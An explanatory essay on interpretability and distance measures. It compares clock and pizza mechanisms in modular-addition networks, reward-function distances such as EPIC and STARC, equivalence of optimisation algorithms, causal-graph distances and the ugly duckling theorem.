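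Because 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. Consider a unit with frequency 11, which responds to a number a according to cos(2π × 11a/p). If p is 66, this equals cos(2πa/6), so the unit responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6. If p is 67, adding 6 to a changes the angle by only about 5 degrees, so the unit responds almost identically to a and a + 6. McCracken and colleagues call a group of numbers that a unit treats alike an approximate coset. In their abstract algorithm, each frequency picks out an approximate coset that contains the answer, and combining several frequencies identifies the answer.

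They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 59, their bound implies that four random frequencies give the right answer a lead of at least 0.4, out of a top score of 4, with probability at least one half. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically in clocks, pizzas and ordinary networks without attention. They also replaced units with fitted waves, and the networks usually stayed accurate. With p = 66, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

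This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common, but there are exceptions. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding (the step that places the numbers on circles) use all the available frequencies, which is 29 for p = 59. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number so much. The shape of the wave may not be essential either, since *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square waves also become perfectly accurate as they get wider.

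McCracken and colleagues accept that clocks and pizzas differ in detail. They compare them to implementations of breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph, which programmers call by one name whatever data structures they use. Their abstract algorithm doesn't specify how a network combines a and b, which is where the clock and pizza methods differ, so we should expect it to cover both.

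### The same shape inside

Several of the same researchers soon made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with ordinary and constant attention use the same algorithm, with internal values that form the same shapes. They look at the inputs to the first layer of units after attention, before relu is applied. For most units, this input has the form

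cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are learned shifts. If the two shifts are equal, this becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The input then depends on a and b only through the sum of their points, which is twice the pizza method's midpoint. Across all pairs, these sums fill a disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the network keeps both points separately, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. Neither case can produce the clock method's circle.

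Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation among units that shared a frequency, and the input pairs formed a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds and found the input pair to which each unit responded most. With either kind of attention, a was usually close to b in this pair, as equal shifts would produce. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the distributions of these pairs for the two kinds of attention were only about 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Those for networks that join the embeddings of a and b end to end were 0.17 to 0.29 from those for the other three kinds.

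They also counted the holes in the shapes at each layer, since a circle has one hole and a disc has none. With both kinds of attention, the first layer usually gave a disc, and later layers gave a disc or a circle. This evidence is less exact because the method is poor at detecting small holes. In every case they checked by hand, an apparent disc in the final scores was really a ring with a hole too small for the method to detect.

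### Where the two sides disagree

| What one compares | Constant attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | all correct | all correct |
| Frequencies | a few | a few |
| Shape of first-layer inputs, for one frequency | disc | disc |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |

Most of these findings are compatible. Zhong and colleagues measured how the final scores depend on the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the shape formed by the values partway through the network. Two networks can form the same disc and still differ in how sensitive their scores are to each input.

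The one real disagreement is whether a trained network ever uses the pure clock method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say it is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. Their disc is good evidence against a pure clock, but it leaves up to 1% of the variation unexplained, and a feature with very little variation can still carry the answer, as in the earlier example of brightness and cats. They also report that a few units in networks with ordinary attention respond directly to a + b, so attention does some multiplying.

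When they recalculated Zhong's two measures on many networks, neither measure always separated the two kinds of attention. They conclude that the measures mainly detect how far apart a unit's two shifts are, and that the two kinds of network are close. But in their own results, the two kinds were 0.775 apart on gradient symmetricity, labeled a "very strong difference" in their table, and only 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance. So the measures can't reliably classify a single network, but the two kinds still differ on them on average.

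Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also propose that all these networks, including those with a torus, approximate the same map from the points for a and b to the point for a + b. This map is modular addition written in coordinates, so any accurate network that starts and ends with circles approximates it. At this level, saying that two networks share an algorithm therefore adds little to saying they compute the same function.

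Researchers had every weight of these networks and could run them on every input, but they couldn't settle whether the networks were the same until they chose a level of description. The right level depends on what someone wants to predict. The abstract algorithm is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will learn for a larger p. Predicting which sums will go wrong when a circle is removed requires the distinction between clocks and pizzas.

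### From addition to groups

Sometimes a change of coordinates removes an apparent difference between computations. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to need all frequencies, which suggested a method unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows that they seemed to need them all only because they were analysed as if they were adding. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Relabelling the numbers by their exponents turns multiplication into addition, and with these labels the networks use only a few frequencies.

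A similar dispute concerns groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo. One example, called S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network receives two rearrangements and has to output the result of doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks represent each rearrangement as a grid of numbers, or matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) to get ρ(ab), then gives each candidate c the score

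trace of ρ(abc⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. For the more important set, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the relevant units, but removing it raised the network's error from almost zero to above that of random guessing. Networks trained from different starting weights often used different sets of matrices. They therefore say that the networks share general principles but not specific features.

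Stander et al. (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, described a different method for the same problem, based on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. A typical unit's input is close to zero when the combined rearrangement sends one particular object to one particular place, as 24 of the 120 rearrangements do. Many such units together can identify the answer. Stander et al. write that Chughtai and colleagues' paper "alleges to find a different algorithm".

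*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both earlier papers had described real properties of the units, but neither had fully explained how the units work together. In the new account, each matrix shuffles a fixed set of arrows. For example, one set of matrices for S₅ has five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the five objects shuffles the arrows in the same way. The weights that connect a single unit to one of the inputs have this structure exactly when they have both of the earlier properties. The account also explains why networks learn some matrices more often than others of the same size. One set needs at least 5 arrows and 25 units, and networks learn it more often than another that needs 10 arrows and 100 units.

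Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. A program uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network, without running the network on every pair. They trained 100 networks on S₅, and the guaranteed minimum from the subgroup explanation was 0% for all of them. The explanation with arrows gave a minimum of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and the calculation took about a third as long as testing every pair.

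Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation. By contrast, the interventions used by Stander et al. can support a wrong explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that couldn't be using the subgroup method, the results still pointed towards that method.

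McCracken and colleagues cite the subgroup findings as a reason to expect approximate cosets in networks trained on any group. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the properties found by both earlier papers, so by that standard they all use the same algorithm. But Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. In many of the others, they found that some pairs of arrows were missing, or that units did not share a setting when they should have.

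## Distances built for one stated purpose

The dispute over clocks and pizzas was hard to settle partly because nobody had stated what the comparison was for. Where researchers have stated a purpose, they have found distances with provable guarantees. The most developed of these distances compare reward functions, which score an agent's behaviour.

A reward function gives the agent a number for each step, depending on its state, its action and the state it reaches. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is below 1. People often can't write down a reward function that captures what they want, so researchers train a model to infer one from choices or demonstrations. They then need to know how far the learned function is from the true one.

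Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that watching an agent trained on a learned reward function can't show whether bad behavior comes from the reward function or from the training, and that it misses some errors. Suppose the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks A first and C above B. The agent still goes to A, so the error goes unnoticed. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst option.

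### Why subtracting the numbers misleads

Suppose an agent chooses A, B or C at every step, in a world with only one state. The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the Euclidean distance from the true rewards to each of three learned reward functions.

| Learned rewards for A, B, C | Order of preference | Euclidean distance from (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 12, 10 | A, B, C | 19.1 |
| 2, 0, 1 | A, C, B | 1.4 |
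| 0, 1, 2 | C, B, A | 2.8 |

The function in the top row is the true one doubled, plus 10. It leads to exactly the same behaviour, yet it is by far the most distant. Conversely, dividing both the true rewards and the reversed ones by 1,000 reduces the distance between them to 0.0028, although they still rank all behaviours in opposite order.

With several states, there are many more harmless changes. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. A programmer might use it to encourage an agent in a maze to move towards the exit. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

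(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

The shaping terms cancel except for the one that depends on the starting state, which the agent can't change. Shaping can therefore change every reward without changing which policy is best. In a world with one state, it adds the same constant to every reward.

### Remove, normalise, measure

Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. To remove shaping, it replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

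R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is the average over random states S and S′ and random actions A, drawn from distributions the user chooses. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels out.

EPIC then normalises and measures at once. If ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted reward functions over some distribution of moves, the distance is

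√((1 − ρ)/2).

This distance lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying either function by a positive number doesn't change it. In the example, removing shaping means subtracting the mean. The true rewards become (1, 0, −1), and the three sets of learned rewards become (2, 0, −2), (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). If each action has equal weight, their correlations with the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and −1, so the distances are 0, 0.5 and 1.

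Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, follow the same outline but remove one more kind of harmless difference. When an action has random results, only the average reward matters. Paying 10 for heads and nothing for tails on a fair coin is worth the same as paying 5 either way. A STARC distance ignores how a reward function divides the payment among the possible results. One way to do this is to replace the reward for action a in state s with

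E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the state that the action actually leads to, and V(s) is the total discounted reward that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, would collect from s. One then divides each adjusted function by its length and measures how far apart the results are. Both steps allow several definitions of length, which is why STARC is a family of distances. With Euclidean length, the three learned functions are at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the true one.

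### What a STARC distance guarantees

Let J₁(π) be the total that policy π can expect under the true reward function R₁, and J₂(π) the total under the learned one, R₂. Suppose training on R₂ moves the agent from π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ scores at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where the constant U depends on the environment and on the chosen version of STARC. The left side is the true loss, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible policies. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, as a share of what is at stake, however far training gets. They also prove a converse. For any two reward functions, there is some move of this kind whose loss is at least a fixed fraction of the same product, so a large distance always means that a costly move exists.

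With learned rewards of (2, 0, 1) in the example, an agent that divides its time equally between A and B averages 1, and so does one that always chooses C. Switching from the first policy to the second is therefore allowed, and it reduces the true average from 1.5 to 0.

| Learned rewards | EPIC | STARC | Largest true loss, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 12, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
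| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% |

Someone who compared only the best policies would find no loss in the middle row, since both reward functions favour A.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two pseudometrics with both guarantees agree up to constant factors, and they call their work "essentially a complete answer" to how one should measure the distance between reward functions. That claim is a little strong, because two distances that agree up to constant factors can still differ on which of two learned reward functions is nearer to the true one.

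The choice also makes some difference in practice. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and checked how well each distance correlated with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward function. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a STARC distance with Euclidean length, and 0.873 when they measured length by adding up absolute values. In larger environments, they had to estimate the distance from samples. For a simulated robot arm, the estimates were in the right order but inaccurate. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped copy, although the true distance is 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward function and 1.71 for the exact opposite.

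### What EPIC lacks

EPIC's distance also gives an upper limit on the loss, but that limit grows with the size of the rewards instead of the gap between the best and worst policies, which can be tiny even when the rewards are huge. For example, two reward functions might agree on huge rewards for physically impossible moves and disagree about everything the agent can do. If EPIC's distribution includes the impossible moves, the correlation is high and the distance is close to 0, yet an agent that follows the wrong function could end up with the worst policy. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two functions that rank all policies identically, because it doesn't remove differences in how they divide rewards among the random outcomes of an action.

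These criticisms are correct when the agent's environment is known. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that still means something when the environment changes, since a move that is impossible in training may be possible later. In their example, two reward functions for a small grid with a cliff have the same best policy if every step goes where the agent intends, but different ones if it can slip. EPIC puts them 0.27 apart. They also point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well, so no reward function causes any loss. STARC therefore seems better for a known environment, and EPIC may still be useful for an unknown one.

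### Which states to count

EPIC's result depends on a distribution over states that the user must supply, which looks like the arbitrary choice that a distance was meant to avoid. The dependence is easiest to see when the reward depends only on the state reached. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that EPIC then compares only how the two rewards vary from state to state. A state that the distribution almost never includes therefore has almost no effect on the result.

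Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to match the true function except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its measured distance from the true function was 0.017 on states visited by an agent acting at random, 0.00005 on states visited by an expert, and 0.397 on states visited by a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage scored about −30 on the true reward, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward. Anyone who had checked only the expert's states would have approved a reward function that fails badly. Mirage was an extreme case, though, and four ordinary learned functions kept the same ranking under all three distributions of states.

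Giving every state equal weight puts most of the weight on states that most agents never visit. It would be better to use the states that the agent will visit, but those depend on the policy it learns, which nobody knows before training. The objection is therefore right that the choice of distribution isn't forced, but the theory shows how a bad choice weakens the guarantee. EPIC's limit on the loss is proportional to K, which measures how much more often some move occurs under the best policies than in the distribution. If the best policies make a move that the distribution leaves out, no such K exists and EPIC doesn't guarantee any limit on the loss.

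STARC's theorems don't need such a distribution, though estimating the distance in a large environment does require a decision about which moves to sample.

### Optimisation methods that make the same queries

For some classes of algorithm, even a yes-or-no test of equivalence works well. Many optimisation methods look for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly evaluating its gradient. Methods are proposed regularly, and it can be hard to tell whether one is new or an old method in different notation. Zhao, Lessard and Udell (2021), in *An automatic system to detect equivalence between iterative algorithms*, count two methods as equivalent if, from suitable starting points, they evaluate the gradient at the same sequence of points.

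The reflected gradient method and optimistic mirror descent look different. Their rules, in the version without constraints, are

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηF(2xₖ − xₖ₋₁) and

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − 2ηF(yₖ) + ηF(yₖ₋₁),

where F is the gradient and η sets the size of the steps. Let yₖ = 2xₖ − xₖ₋₁, the point at which the reflected method asks for the gradient. Its rule gives xₖ − xₖ₋₁ = −ηF(yₖ₋₁), so xₖ = yₖ + ηF(yₖ₋₁). The next query is then

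yₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ₊₁ − xₖ = xₖ − 2ηF(yₖ) = yₖ − 2ηF(yₖ) + ηF(yₖ₋₁),

which is the rule for optimistic mirror descent.

Software can make this check automatically. Apart from computing gradients, the methods that Zhao and colleagues cover only add numbers and multiply them by constants, so each method can be summarised by a transfer function, a formula that turns the list of answers into the list of queries. If multiplying by z means moving one step ahead, both methods above have the formula −η(2z − 1)/(z(z − 1)), while ordinary gradient descent has −η/(z − 1). Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because these methods are a very small class of programs.

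How similar two algorithms look is a poor guide to whether they are equivalent. *Algebraic characterization of equivalence between oracle-based iterative algorithms* (Lessard and Udell, 2025) gives two methods that look alike, but only one is equivalent to gradient descent, even though it stores two lists of numbers and gradient descent stores one.

The relation is useful for checking whether a proof that one method converges also covers another. It isn't suited to choosing which version to run, since equivalent methods can differ in how much computation they need and how they handle rounding errors, as Zhao and colleagues note. It also leaves out methods whose steps shrink according to a schedule, and it doesn't measure how similar two methods are if they aren't equivalent.

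### Causal graphs judged by their predictions

A causal graph has arrows from causes to their effects. The simplest way to score a guessed graph is to count its wrong arrows. The structural intervention distance instead counts wrong predictions. An ordered pair of variables X and Y adds one to the distance if someone who trusted the guessed graph, and knew all the observed probabilities, would wrongly predict what happens to Y when somebody changes X.

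Suppose that rain makes roads wet and wet roads cause accidents, with no other connections. One guess adds an arrow from rain straight to accidents. Another reverses the arrow between rain and wet roads. Each has one wrong arrow, but their consequences are very different. The extra arrow allows for a direct effect, which the probabilities then reveal to be zero, so all six predictions are right and the distance is 0. The reversed arrow makes three predictions wrong:

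- hosing down the road changes the chance of rain;
- making it rain leaves the road dry;
- making it rain has no effect on accidents.

This distance isn't a metric, because swapping the true graph and the guess can change it. If rain had a direct effect on accidents and the guess left it out, one prediction would be wrong, so the distance would be 1 instead of 0. A guess with every possible arrow, all pointing from earlier causes to later effects, always has a distance of 0. Such a guess is fine for predicting the effects of a policy, but useless for finding out which causes act directly.

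### The ugly duckling theorem

Each of these distances ignores some differences and counts others. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem explains why this is unavoidable. It counts membership in any set of the objects as a property. With four objects, there are 2⁴ = 16 properties, including one that none of them has. Any two objects share exactly four properties, because a set that contains both can include or leave out each of the other two. With n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

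Every set of programs drawn from Subtract, Renamed, Remainder and Table defines a property, which is belonging to that set. Subtract and Renamed both belong to the set of just those two, which we might describe as "repeatedly subtracts". Subtract and Table also have their own set of two, even if its description is strange. If all properties count equally, Subtract is as much like Table as it is like Renamed. Each pair also differs in eight properties, so counting differences gives a metric in which all non-identical programs are the same distance apart.

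The theorem is correct, but nobody accepts its premise in practice. People give more weight to "repeatedly subtracts" than to an arbitrary list of programs. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) makes this precise by weighting each property according to the length of the programs that generate its set. A temperature-like parameter controls how strongly short programs dominate. At low temperature only the shortest program counts, which recovers information distance, while at high temperature all programs count almost equally and the theorem's conclusion holds again.

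Description length is a reasonable source of weights, but it depends on the language in which the description is written, and someone still has to choose the temperature. The theorem proves that a distance needs weights, but it doesn't imply that all weights are equally good. STARC's weights come from the loss an agent would suffer, and the structural intervention distance's weights come from the predictions someone wants to make.

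### Whether the weights depend on values

*Distance Functions are Hard* goes further and suggests that the distances researchers want are "inherently value-laden", which would make defining one as hard as specifying human values for an AI system.

One commenter doubts this, arguing that if there were an AI system for each possible set of goals, almost all of the systems could agree on one metric for concepts and use it in their thinking with negligible loss, though they could never agree on goals. The commenter adds that if the metric had a bias, each system could correct for it. Another commenter replied that "almost all" requires a way of weighting sets of goals, which is a kind of value judgement.

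STARC gives the optimistic commenter some support. Two agents with opposite goals in the same environment could both use the same STARC distance, since its formula compares any two reward functions and doesn't depend on the user's own. But they agree on it because both want to know about the same kind of loss. The argument about correcting for bias is weaker, because a user can't recover a difference that a metric has discarded. If a distance compares only outputs, someone with a slow computer can't use it to tell Subtract from Remainder. A metric that discarded nothing would avoid this problem, but each user would still have to decide which differences matter.

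Another comment on the post seems closer to the truth. Different distances suit different tasks, and values determine how much someone cares about each task, so nobody needs to find the best distance overall. Choosing a distance by task greatly reduces the role of values when the task is definite, such as predicting the effect of an intervention. It helps functional decision theory less, because the task there is to decide whose choices count as linked to one's own, and people disagree about that.

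### Distances learned from examples

Learning a distance from data, as face-recognition systems do, can avoid the need to write one down, but the training labels already reflect a purpose. The same photographs grouped by mood instead of by person would produce a different distance. The faulty labels in BigCloneBench show the risk of using labels made for one question to answer another.

A commenter who works with such systems added that finding a good distance is also a well-known problem in machine learning and is not much easier than specifying a good objective. The commenter was more hopeful about training in which people keep giving the system feedback, though this takes a lot of human work.

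Some uses need an exact distance, so a learned one isn't enough even if it usually works. A tiny change to an image's pixels can make a classifier confidently mistake a panda for a gibbon. Researchers who want to prove that no small change can fool a classifier need an exact definition of "small". If they used a learned distance, the proof would be only as reliable as the network that computes it, and small changes might fool that network too. Counting changes in pixels gives an exact definition, but it doesn't always match what people see. *Distance Functions are Hard* describes a slightly altered picture of a cat that looked like a dog to people, although the researchers who made it had assumed that such small changes leave the right answer the same.
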